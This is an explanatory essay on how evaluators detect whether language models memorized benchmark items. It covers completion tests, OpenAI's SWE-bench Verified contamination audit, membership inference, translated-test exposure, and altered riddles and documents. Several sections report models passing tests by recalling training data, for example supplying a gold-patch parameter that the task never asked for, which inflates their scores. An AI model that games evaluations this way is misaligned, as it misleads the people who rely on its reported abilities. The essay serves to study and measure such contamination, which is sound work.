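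AIME is a yearly American competition, and its 2025 problems appeared after Qwen2.5. The drop to zero on these and on LiveMathBench suggests that the model completed the older problems from memory. It hardly ever completed problems from Minerva Math, which dates from 2022, so a test can be public for years without a model memorizing it.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of MATH-500 problems when 40% of each question was cut off, compared with 72.2% when the questions were complete.

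Testing whether a model can complete a partial problem can produce false alarms when little of the problem is missing. When shown 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly completed five of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and Llama completed three, though neither model could have trained on them.

The completion test can also miss text that a model has memorized. Putting the truncated MATH-500 problems into Qwen's official chat format lowered the same model's accuracy on them from 53.6% to 20.2%. Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. The base version of the newer Qwen3-14B exactly completed 43.6% of the problems, while the fine-tuned version completed only 7.4%. The fine-tuned version may have forgotten the text, or it may still retain it but be less likely to continue a prompt word for word. Most models that people would want to check have been fine-tuned.

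### What this did to a claim about reinforcement learning

Several groups had reported that reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5's scores on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. The same training did little for Llama. Wu and colleagues considered two explanations. Qwen2.5 might be so strong at math that almost any training would bring out its ability, or it might have memorized the test, so that the training only made the answers easier to retrieve.

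Researchers generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems, and kept another 300 of each for validation. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts it made before this training. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. When the researchers inverted the rewards, so that accurate answers earned the least, performance collapsed.

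The researchers also suggest how random rewards could strengthen a model's recall of memorized answers. Their training method limits a token's probability to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its previous value. Random rewards therefore keep a token with a probability of 0.5 between 0.4 and 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability, so it doesn't stop the probability from rising. Training then reinforces whatever the model already strongly favours, which on MATH-500 was often a memorized answer.

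Much of the original gain came from the model learning to handle the chat format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on the complete MATH-500 problems in that format, compared with 72.2% without it.

Together, these findings are good reason to distrust claims about random rewards that are based on Qwen2.5 and MATH-500. Wu and colleagues also claim that their results rule out mathematical ability as the explanation, which seems too strong. Newness is not the only difference between random arithmetic and competition mathematics, and they used a graded reward for the arithmetic instead of a right-or-wrong one. Newly written competition problems would have been a closer comparison.

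### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit in which one model questioned others about SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark. The benchmark has 500 tasks, each based on a real issue in one of 12 public Python projects. For each task, a model receives a description of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. The project's own fix, called the gold patch, is public.

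OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task came from Django, a framework for building websites, and its tests required a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning before answering that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", referring to versions of Django, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django did add it in version 4.1, so the model was evidently using information about the project's later history.

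OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models for contamination: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For every task, GPT-5 received the identifier, the description, the gold patch and the tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details of the task, and could vary the instructions, the question and the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information the reply contained and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". Another judge checked the strong cases to see whether GPT-5 had revealed too much. OpenAI staff reviewed the strong examples that the company published.

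All three models reproduced specific details of some tasks. In the clearest example, GPT-5 gave Gemini 3 Flash only the identifier of a Django task, and Gemini returned details of the description and the fix, including the correct line numbers. The fix changed the end of a pattern for valid usernames from `$` to `\Z` in two places.

GPT-5.2 received an identifier and a hint that some code shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It named the class and method and wrote the condition from the gold patch, `if username is None or password is None`. The password check is the best evidence of memory, because the hint didn't mention a password. However, GPT-5.2 put the condition at the top of the function, whereas the gold patch puts it after two lines that can fill in a missing username. GPT-5.2's version would therefore have broken some logins, and OpenAI's description of it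 as the exact gold patch isn't quite right.

Claude Opus 4.5 identified the file and function for a task from Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a comment and the four lines of code below it. The gold patch deleted those lines, so they were already in Astropy's public code before the fix. Quoting them is good evidence that Claude had trained on the code but weaker evidence that it had seen the fix.

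OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks showed strong contamination. The audit shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it can't be used to estimate how much their scores would fall without that exposure. The same procedure found rarer and milder signs of contamination on a newer test, SWE-bench Pro.

The publication's most quoted figure, 59.4%, is the share of tasks found to be seriously flawed, not a measure of contamination. It comes from a separate review of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task. In 35.5% of the tasks the tests required particular implementation details, in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description did not mention, and 5.1% had other faults. The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the full benchmark, and the engineers did not review the 362 tasks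 outside this sample.

The flaws do make contamination more useful to a model. If a description omits something that the tests require, a model that has memorized the fix can supply it, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`. A checker could apply this to law by describing cases so briefly that no lawyer could predict the results, or by giving only the citation, as some tests on court decisions do. A model that usually got the results right would probably be recalling them. The checker would need many cases, since a guess about who won is right about half the time.

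### Guessing a hidden answer option

The wrong options in a multiple-choice question can also reveal that a model has seen the question before. A checker hides one wrong option, tells the model which option is correct, and asks it for the missing text. Knowledge of the subject isn't enough to reproduce the examiner's exact wording of a wrong answer, so an exact match suggests that the model has seen the question.

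Reddy and Karmakar tried this with six models on their 513 MMLU questions. On average, the models reproduced 14.2% of the hidden options exactly. When a long word in each question was blanked out instead, the models restored it 47.4% of the time. Reddy and Karmakar counted a question as memorized if a model restored either the missing word or at least half of the hidden option. By this measure, the models had memorized an average of 72.5% of the questions.

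This estimate is probably far too high. It assumes that a model without memorization would score about 5% for half of an option and close to zero for a missing word, which is true only if the model guesses at random. Anyone who reads well can fill in many missing words, and wrong options often follow a pattern, especially when they are numbers. Scores on newly written questions would be a fairer baseline.

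One of the models, DeepSeek-R1, matched at least half of the hidden option in 76.6% of cases but never restored an option or a word exactly. Reddy and Karmakar take this as a sign of diffuse memory. But the same model answered only 29% of ordinary four-option questions correctly, barely above chance, so a fault in how they collected its answers seems at least as likely an explanation.

The method also has limited use in law. Bar exam questions have wrong options, but court decisions do not.

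### Membership inference

Membership inference means deciding from a model's probabilities whether a particular text was in its training data. One widely used method is Min-K% Prob, which Shi and colleagues introduced. It assumes that an unseen text will usually contain a few words to which the model gives a very low probability, and that a text from the training data will contain fewer of them. The score is the average log probability of the least likely tokens:

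Min-K%(*x*) = (1/*E*) × Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁)

The sum covers the *k*% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and *E* is the number of those tokens. Shi and colleagues found that *k* = 20 worked best.

If a sentence about Gideon has ten tokens, the score depends on the two least likely. A model that hasn't seen the sentence might give "poolroom" a probability of 0.001 and another token 0.01. The natural logarithms are −6.9 and −4.6, and their average, the score, is −5.8. A model trained on the sentence might give the same tokens 0.1 and 0.2, for a score of −2.0. With a threshold of −4, the checker would correctly classify the sentence as unseen by the first model and seen by the second.

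Researchers usually report the accuracy of such methods as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Shi and colleagues reported an average AUC of 0.72 on WikiMIA, a test they built from Wikipedia articles. The seen articles dated from before 2017, and the unseen ones described events from 2023 onwards.

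Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain a serious flaw in this design in *CheckMIABench*. Old and new articles differ in subject and style, so one can separate them without consulting a model. They cite a simple word-count classifier that recognized 94.7% of the old articles while misclassifying only 5% of the new ones. It did far better than the best method proposed for the test.

Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison with Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies during training and published the order of the data. Wang's team took the copies from step 97,000 and compared texts the models had already trained on with texts that came later. The developers had shuffled the data, so the two groups should not differ systematically in any other way. Word-count classifiers now did no better than chance. Min-K% and five other published methods also did no better than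 chance on models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The AUC of Min-K% stayed between 0.489 and 0.502.

Training many reference models for comparison works somewhat better but takes much more computing power. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) did this on more than 20 billion tokens in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. Their attack worked on models with up to a billion parameters, but its AUC remained below 0.7 in practical settings. Few checkers would have the resources to do this for a large commercial model.

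None of these experiments included a model as large as those companies now sell, and larger models memorize more. Most of the texts had also appeared only about once in training. In a separate experiment with planted test questions, Shi and colleagues found that questions were easier to detect when they appeared more often. Membership inference might therefore work for *Gideon*, but a checker can safely assume that a model has seen it. The method is weakest for obscure cases, where it is unclear whether the model has seen them.

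According to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), Min-K% tends to misclassify unseen text made up of common words as training data. It could therefore misclassify a new court opinion full of stock phrases. An improved version, Min-K%++, corrects for how predictable each word is, but it needs the model's probabilities for its entire vocabulary, which closed models such as GPT-3 do not provide.

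### Comparing the published order with shuffled ones

Oren and colleagues developed a method with a known false-alarm rate. It applies to a whole test file whose questions are in an arbitrary order. A model that has never seen the file should not favour that order over any other, but a model trained on the file may have memorized the order.

The checker divides the file into sections of neighbouring questions, say 50, and computes for each section

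*s* = log *p*(published order) − average log *p*(shuffled orders)

If the model has not seen the file, *s* should average about zero across the sections. A standard statistical test gives a p-value, the probability of an average at least this far above zero in a model that never saw the file. A checker who treats every p-value below 0.05 as a sign of contamination will wrongly flag about 5% of the models that never saw the file.

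To see how much exposure the method could detect, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, and planted ten test sets in the data. For the seven sets that appeared at least ten times, the p-values were below one in ten billion. The three that appeared once had p-values of 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48, so the method missed them. In a further experiment, the method began to detect test sets at two copies and became fairly reliable at around four.

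They also applied it to open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and found little evidence of contamination on eight public tests. The strongest result was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral on a set of science questions. They treated it as borderline because one such value is not very surprising among so many comparisons.

The method needs the model's probabilities for long passages, and it detects only copies that preserve the order of the file. It also fails if that order is not arbitrary, which Oren and colleagues suspect is true of at least 14 of MMLU's 57 files. Most collections of court decisions would have the same problem. Casebooks arrange cases by topic or date, so a model could assign a higher probability to *Betts* coming before *Gideon* just because it has learned that *Gideon* overruled *Betts*. A company that publishes its own canon could make the method usable by shuffling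 the cases once before publication.

### How translation hides exposure

Most of these methods look for wording that the model has seen. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) tested whether the methods still work when the wording changes but the content does not. They fine-tuned four open models on Arabic translations of MMLU's test questions and then gave the models the English originals.

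All four models scored higher after seeing the full translated test. Mistral 7B rose from 57.7% to 69.0%, Llama 3.2 1B from 33.2% to 43.1%, Gemma 3 1B from 22.0% to 28.4% and Qwen3 1.7B from 55.3% to 58.1%. Min-K%++ did not detect the exposure in any of them, with AUCs between 0.33 and 0.44. A version of the hidden-option test checked whether the models still gave an option's old position after the options were reshuffled. Only Llama gave the old position far more often than chance, 64% of the time at one level of exposure compared with an expected 25%.

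The exposed models also received more training overall, which may explain some of the gain. Their exposure was also more concentrated than in an ordinary leak. Results were mixed on a reading test that supplies the relevant passage with each question, and Mistral's score fell sharply at full exposure.

Abbas and colleagues suggest checking whether a model gives the same answer in English, Arabic and French. Agreement rose in all four models after exposure, from 27% to 85% for Gemma. But a model that understands the question should also give the same answer in every language, so high agreement alone is not evidence of contamination.

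### Whether the answer depends on exposure

Even a perfect detector would show only that a model had seen a case, not whether its answer depends on having seen it. Feldman's definition of memorization, described earlier, does measure this dependence, because it compares a model trained on the example with one trained without it. Evaluators can rarely make that comparison for a commercial model.

A model that has seen a case might have been able to solve it anyway. Qwen2.5 had plainly memorized much of MATH-500, but it could also solve arithmetic problems it had never seen, and did so better than Llama, so it might have solved any particular MATH-500 problem without having memorized it. The `edit_only` episode is stronger evidence that a model relied on having seen the case, because the description did not contain the detail that the tests required.

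Dependence can also go undetected, as it probably did with the translated questions. A negative result therefore doesn't prove that a model has not seen a case, and is useful only with an estimate of how much exposure the method would have caught. Oren and colleagues base such an estimate on test sets they planted, and think it unlikely that the open models they examined had seen most of the public tests more than two to ten times. Under the same limit, a model could still have seen a court's opinion and several accounts of the result.

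## What happens when a familiar case is altered?

Altering a case can show more directly than detection whether a model's answer depends on having seen that case. A tester edits a case the model probably knows, then checks whether the answer changes when it should and not otherwise. This requires no access to training data or probabilities, so anyone who can send questions to a model can do it. The results are harder to interpret, because an edit can make a case more difficult or confusing as well as less familiar.

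### The surgeon riddle

*Decoding Stumpers* (2023), a comparison of language models with people, uses a version of a well-known riddle. A father and son have a traffic accident. The father dies and the son goes to hospital, where the surgeon sees him and cries out, "OMG, it is my son!" How could this be true? The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The riddle has been around since the 1970s, and it works because many people picture a surgeon as a man.

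To alter the case without changing the answer, the checker might write that a man and his daughter capsize in a canoe, the man drowns, and a helicopter takes the girl to a clinic, where the anaesthetist says, "That's my daughter." Referring to the anaesthetist as "her" would give the answer away. The father is dead and the anaesthetist is the girl's parent, so the answer is still the mother. Adding an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the canoe, should make no difference either. A model that solves the original but fails on these versions was probably relying on the wording.

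For a version with a different answer, the checker might write that a boy is hurt in a traffic accident and that the surgeon, who is the boy's father, says he can't operate on his own son, and then ask who the surgeon is. A model that answers "the boy's mother" has matched the text to the familiar riddle but failed to use the stated fact that the surgeon is the boy's father.

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, and at Rabin Medical Center in Israel tried this on several commercial models in a study published in July 2025. In their version, they stated that the boy's father was the surgeon, but some of the models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother.

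A checker needs both kinds of change, because each catches a weakness that the other misses.

| What produces the model's answers | Answer-preserving version | Answer-changing version |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the exact wording | Often wrong | May be right or wrong |
| Memory of the story and its answer | Right | Wrong |
| A habit of taking every riddle literally | Wrong | Right |
| Applying the relevant relationship to the facts | Right | Right |

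A model could easily acquire the habit in the third row because altered riddles are also popular. Mount Sinai's public announcement, for example, describes the altered surgeon riddle and gives the correct answer. A model trained on such pages may pass by memory again, so an altered case doesn't stay unfamiliar for long after it is published.

The wording of an alteration also needs care. If the father still dies in the accident and the text then calls the surgeon the boy's father, the story either contradicts itself or describes a boy with two fathers. An unexpected answer to such an unclear question isn't necessarily a mistake.

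### Changing the rules of a task

A checker can also keep the question the same and change the rule that governs it, for example by asking how a Florida judge should have ruled on Gideon's request in 1950. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) made changes of this kind to 11 tasks and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early Claude and PaLM-2 on them. The scores are now out of date, but the design is still useful.

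Each task had a default version with the usual rule and at least one version with a less common rule, which the instructions stated. In one task, the models added two-digit numbers in base 10 and in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. Base 9 has no digit above 8, so 7 + 2 gives 0 with 1 to carry. The next column, 2 + 6 + 1, also gives 0 with 1 to carry, so the sum is 100. Both sums use the same procedure of adding columns and carrying, but in base 9 a column carries when it reaches 9 instead of 10.

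Other tasks used an invented version of the programming language Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, guitar chords on retuned strings, and logical deductions from premises that contradict common sense.

A model might fail because it ignored or misunderstood the new rule. To check for this, the researchers added a much easier question that depended on the same rule. In the addition task, they asked which number follows a given one. A model that says 10 follows 8 in base 9 has at least grasped what base 9 is. GPT-4 usually passed these checks, yet it did consistently and substantially worse under the unusual rules. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On most tasks the models still did better than chance, so some of their ability carried over.

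In arithmetic, how common a rule is mattered more than how close it is to the usual one. All four models added better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to 10, but people write about 8 and 16 far more often because computers use them. In a task on compass directions, swapping north and south usually reduced performance the least. The researchers suggest this is because some plotting software inverts the vertical axis. These patterns suggest that the models did better with rules that were more common in their training data.

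Wu, Qiu and colleagues also found that models that scored well under the usual rules tended to score well under the altered ones, as expected if some of the ability was general. They conclude that a model can reason and recite at the same time, to varying degrees. As the numbers grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell slowly in base 10 but much faster in the other bases. A model that has memorized many base-10 sums and can also carry digits, with some mistakes, would produce this pattern.

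The altered tasks may be harder in themselves, a weakness of the comparison that Wu, Qiu and colleagues discuss. Adding in base 11 may be harder because there is one more digit to deal with, and sums in base 9 are longer on average. Another task asked for a particular note of a famous melody in an unusual key, which takes an extra step for someone who recalls the note in the usual key and then converts it. The researchers expected that people could handle the altered tasks given enough time, but did not test this. Most adults would probably make more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10, but that wouldn't show that they don't understand addition.

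### Altered questions in medicine

The same difficulty affects a study of medical examination questions. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical test, and replaced the correct option (in one example, "Reassurance") with "None of the other answers". A clinician reviewed every altered question, and the researchers kept the 68 for which the new option was correct. Six models answered both versions of these questions and explained their reasoning step by step.

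All six models did worse on the altered version. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. Both are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Llama 3.3 70B, a standard model, fell from 80.9% to 42.6%, and the other three standard models lost between 26 and 37 percentage points. The researchers argue that a model that reasons about the medicine should score the same on both versions, because the patient and the right treatment have not changed.

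However, the task has changed. In the original, a test-taker can choose the option that looks best without being sure of it. In the altered version, they have to reject every specific treatment on offer, including one that would be a reasonable second choice. Doctors might well find this harder too, but Bedi and colleagues did not test doctors on the two versions. They could also have made the same change to unpublished questions. If scores fell just as far on those, the drop would be due to the new format and have little to do with familiarity.

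The differences between the models are more informative than the drop in scores, since all six answered the same questions. DeepSeek-R1 lost only six correct answers, so a model can handle the format. But a model might lose more because it memorized more or because it is worse at ruling out options, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) instead uses questions written to break the patterns of ordinary medical questions. Models did worse on these than on conventional ones. The study describes this as an *Einstellung* effect, a psychology term for sticking to a familiar method when it doesn't fit. The questions are useful for testing whether a model can detect that the usual method no longer applies. But because they are new questions without matched conventional versions,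 a lower score could again mean that they are harder.

One alteration in the Mount Sinai study largely avoids this objection. In a well-known medical ethics problem, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. The researchers changed the story so that the parents had already consented. Many of the models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal.

The parents' consent makes the problem easier because it removes the conflict between their wishes and the child's life, leaving very little to decide. The mistake is therefore hard to blame on difficulty, and the models must either have missed the consent or failed to use it. An interpreter of a governing text could make the same kind of mistake by applying the settled answer to a famous dispute to people who have no dispute. It is unclear how often models make this mistake, since Mount Sinai reports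 only that "many" did and gives no rates.

Changes that should make no difference can also affect a model's answers. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) tested older models on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a project about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. Changing only the labels of the options changed which values the models seemed to prefer. The larger models could follow the format, so misunderstood instructions do not explain their results. If relabelling the options changes the choice, a single run of the test cannot show which principle the model applies.

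### Riddles with the trick removed

Researchers can test whether an altered item is harder in itself by giving both versions to people. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) did this with 30 riddles from the internet, changing a few words in each to remove the trick and make the obvious answer correct.

In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is simply that Monday comes after Sunday. In another riddle, three doors lead to a fire, an assassin, and a lion that hasn't eaten in three years. The third door is the safest because the lion must have starved. In the altered version the first room is empty and the lion last ate only three days ago, so the first door is the safest.

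Nine models answered all 60 items ten times each. Another model scored the answers, and its scores closely matched a human scorer's on a sample of 240. The researchers also had 100 adults at Princeton University answer six items each, three of each kind, with no time limit. The main scoring accepted any answer that made logical sense, such as that the cowboy's horse was called Sunday and the cowboy left on a Monday.

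| | Original riddles, correct (%) | Altered riddles, correct (%) | Original riddles completed almost word for word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
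| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | – |

The models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. People did much better on the altered versions than on the originals. Across all items, the models scored 67.9% and people 65.8%, so an overall score alone would have hidden the difference.

The human scores make it possible to correct for difficulty:

difference = (models' original score − models' altered score) − (people's original score − people's altered score)

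If an edit makes an item harder by the same number of points for everyone, subtracting the human drop in score from the AI drop removes that effect. Here the result is (84.9 − 50.7) − (50.5 − 80.5), or about 64 percentage points. Anyone who objects that the altered riddles are harder would have to explain why people find them so much easier.

The comparison with people is less complete on memory. The researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, so the human scores measure only how hard the items are for someone who doesn't know the original. They don't measure whether people who have heard the cowboy riddle many times would also say that the horse is called Sunday, though some probably would. The most relevant baseline for a model that has seen a famous case would be an expert who knows that case well, and the study did not include one.

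### Memory of the riddle or memory of the genre

A model may get an altered riddle wrong because it recalls the answer to the original, or because it has learned that questions of this kind always have a trick and invents one. Both explanations are consistent with the finding that 90.8% of the wrong answers relied on a trick where a plain reading was enough.

To test whether models had memorized particular riddles, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked for the rest, a version of the completion test that revealed memorization in Qwen2.5. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 43% of the riddles almost word for word. All nine models could complete the riddle whose answer is an echo, but there were others that no model could complete.

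The researchers then scored how closely a model's completion matched the true text and used that score to predict accuracy on each riddle. A score one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between items, went with 43% higher odds of solving the original and 24% lower odds of solving the altered version. Remembering a riddle's text thus seems to have helped models solve the original but made them more likely to miss the altered version. This is better evidence than the finding that models that completed more riddles also solved more of them, which rests on nine models and might only reflect that stronger models are better at both.

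Memorization of particular riddles probably doesn't explain all the errors. Qwen3.5 completed only one of the 30 riddles almost word for word, yet it answered about half of the altered versions incorrectly. It may have memorized the riddles without their exact wording, as its close paraphrases of many of them suggest, or it may have responded to the riddle genre in general. New questions that sound like riddles but have no famous original would help distinguish these explanations.

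Fascendini and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that suggests a broader pattern. It gave image-processing models drawings arranged like a famous optical illusion in which two equal lines appear to differ in length. The lines in these drawings really did differ, but the models still reported an illusion.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception. It completed as many of the original riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved 86% of the altered versions, while Claude solved 34.6%. So a model can remember a riddle and still respond to the changed fact. A completion test alone would have shown strong signs of exposure in both models, but not the difference in how well they solved the altered riddles.

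### New names and numbers in the same document

An alteration can go further and replace everything recognizable. This method became well known through GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics test that turns 100 short word problems into templates. Each template keeps the sentences and the calculation, and a program fills in different details each time. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, September 2026) applied the method to longer documents.

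The researchers took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme and Toyota, and wrote 12 questions about each. They marked the names, places, dates and numbers in every document, then produced ten versions with invented ones. Rules kept the invented documents coherent. For example, if an article mentions 14 casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. Events must stay in order, and lifespans must be realistic. The researchers checked Wikipedia and the web to make sure the invented people and places did not exist.

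Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the templates and questions, and 15 people corrected them over about 200 hours. Almost half of the question-and-answer pairs needed changes, so altered cases that a model generates automatically may need similar correction.

Some questions ask for a fact stated in the text, and others require a calculation, reasoning about dates, or some other inference. For most purposes, the important questions are those whose answers change with the invented details. The table shows six of the nine models' accuracy on all the questions, followed by the change in accuracy on only the questions whose answers change.

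| Model | Real documents (%) | Invented documents (%) | Change on reasoning questions (points) | Change on questions that only require finding a fact (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7 | 92.3 | −7.8 | −3.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7 | 90.3 | −8.0 | −7.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8 | 88.8 | −6.6 | −5.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3 | 85.9 | −6.5 | −4.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 80.9 | 75.6 | −8.1 | −9.3 |
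| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 | 76.9 | −6.6 | −1.9 |

All nine models did worse on the reasoning questions, and in each case the drop was statistically significant. The largest single drop, 15.7 points, came from Olmo 3 7B Instruct on questions that required an inference other than a calculation or a comparison of dates.

Using one template for both versions rules out some explanations that weaken other studies. Tighidet and colleagues criticize an earlier test, CofCa, for using different questions for the real and the invented documents. CofCa also reported lower scores on invented material, but its invented half may have been harder. In MemoReason, the real and invented versions require the same steps, and averaging over ten versions makes it less likely that one awkward set of numbers distorts the result.

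A template still can't guarantee that two versions are equally difficult. Unfamiliar names might be harder to keep track of, even when they are easy to pronounce. Some of the study's questions allow a partial check, because their answers stay the same in both versions while all the names and numbers around them change. If invented details made documents harder to read, scores should fall on these questions too, but only three of the nine models showed a clear drop. The check is imperfect because these are different questions from the ones whose answers change.

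The models seldom made the mistake one would expect from simple recall. When a model got an invented version wrong, its answer matched the real document's in only 1.0% to 3.2% of the reasoning questions. On altered riddles, however, models mostly gave the kind of answer that suited the original.

One possible explanation is that memory helps the model on the real documents without misleading it on the invented ones. A model that misreads a date in an article about Apollo may still answer correctly from memory. If it misreads a date in an article about an invented space programme, it has no memorized answer to correct the mistake, and there is no reason for its wrong answer to match the real date. This would also explain why most models lost accuracy on questions that only required finding a fact. Tighidet and colleagues do not claim to have identified the mechanism.

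Another of their experiments fits this explanation. When they replaced only some of the names and numbers, accuracy fell as the share replaced approached half, then partly recovered as the documents became entirely fictional. A half-altered document still mentions familiar people and places but contradicts what the model has learned about them. A lightly edited case may therefore be a stricter test than one with every detail replaced, since the familiar details can lead the model to repeat a memorized answer that is now wrong. For example, making Gideon rich but keeping his name and the poolroom would test whether a model can avoid repeating the old result, while changing all the names as well would test whether it can decide the case without relying on that result.

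### Edits that look like mistakes

Some altered items resemble typing errors. If a speaker says that a cowboy arrived on Sunday, stayed a night and left on Monday, and then asks "How is this possible?", a listener may assume that the speaker has garbled the riddle. Answering the intended riddle would then be helpful. A model might do the same for a user, and its response would look like blind repetition of a memorized answer.

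Fascendini and colleagues consider the related defence that expecting a trick is rational if almost every question of this form has one. They reply that the models still failed to check whether the question needed a trick. This reply seems a little harsh when the question is a riddle and nothing depends on the answer, but it is much more convincing for a court case or a medical decision, where someone has to act on the facts as given. If a fact looks wrong, the right response is to say so rather than silently replace it with the fact from a better-known story.

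The human scores also help here, because people saw the same strange questions, with the same "How is this possible?", and mostly took them as written. A checker can also ask the model to list the relevant facts before it answers, much as Wu, Qiu and colleagues first checked whether a model had understood the new rule. If the model correctly states that the parents have consented and then recommends overriding their refusal, misreading no longer plausibly explains the error.

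The typing-error explanation is also weaker for some edits than for others. A writer could mistype a weekday but could hardly add, by accident, a sentence stating that the parents have agreed to the transfusion, and in MemoReason the new details appear throughout whole documents.

### Newer models and longer reasoning

The newer studies use different tasks from the 2023 experiments, so they can't measure how far the old gaps have closed, but they do show that the problem remains. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both from 2026, failed on most of the altered riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model of the same generation, did much better, though its score still fell by ten points.

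None of the nine models in the riddle study used an extended reasoning stage before answering. Many people now use models with that stage turned on, so they might see fewer of these mistakes. In the 2025 medical study, the two reasoning models had the smallest drops, which is consistent with this, but those two differed from the rest in many other ways.

Tighidet and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning more directly. They compared two versions of Olmo 3 7B, one trained to reason at length and one not. On reasoning questions, the version trained to reason was 15.0 points more accurate with real documents and 12.6 points more accurate with invented ones, so the gap between the two kinds of document was slightly larger. They also varied how much reasoning GPT-OSS 20B did. Accuracy on both kinds of document rose from low to medium effort and fell from medium to high. The gap was 3.1 points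 at low effort and about 4.4 points at the other two settings, a difference too small to be sure of.

For strong models, a gap of a few percentage points can mean many more mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 4.3% of the questions wrong with real documents and 7.7% wrong with invented ones, so its error rate was 1.78 times as high with the invented documents. Someone who estimated its reliability from famous material would expect a little over half the errors it makes on unfamiliar material of the same kind.

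## What do held-out and newly written cases show?

An altered case is based on a familiar original, which can help or mislead a model. A tester can avoid this by using cases that have no original in the training data. A model that does well on those cannot be recalling the answers, though it may have trained on thousands of very similar cases.

### Three ways to find an unread case

The most direct way to prevent memorization is to keep the cases private, since nobody can train on a question they don't have. Keeping only part of a test private also lets testers check the rest by comparing results on the two parts. FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had 48 problems in its hardest tier. OpenAI funded the collection and had the problems and solutions for 28 of them, while Epoch kept the other 20 private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath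 Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems across two runs, five of them among the 20 that OpenAI did not have. The sample is tiny, but if access to the solutions had raised the score much, most of the solved problems should have been among the 28 that OpenAI had.

When test questions are private, outsiders cannot check whether they are sound. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that private tests make independent verification harder. The questions are also not fully secret, because anyone who tests a commercial model has to send them to the company that runs it.

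A tester can instead use events from after the training cutoff, and these cases can be public from the start. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automated pipeline that collects real programming tasks from public projects. Its benchmark has 294 tasks from 169 projects, and automation makes it practical to replace them as they get old. This approach depends on the developer reporting the cutoff accurately, and it fails if the model can search the web during the test. A new event may also closely resemble an old one. A bug reported last week may need the same fix as a hundred earlier bugs, and a court decision from last week may apply a settled rule to ordinary facts.

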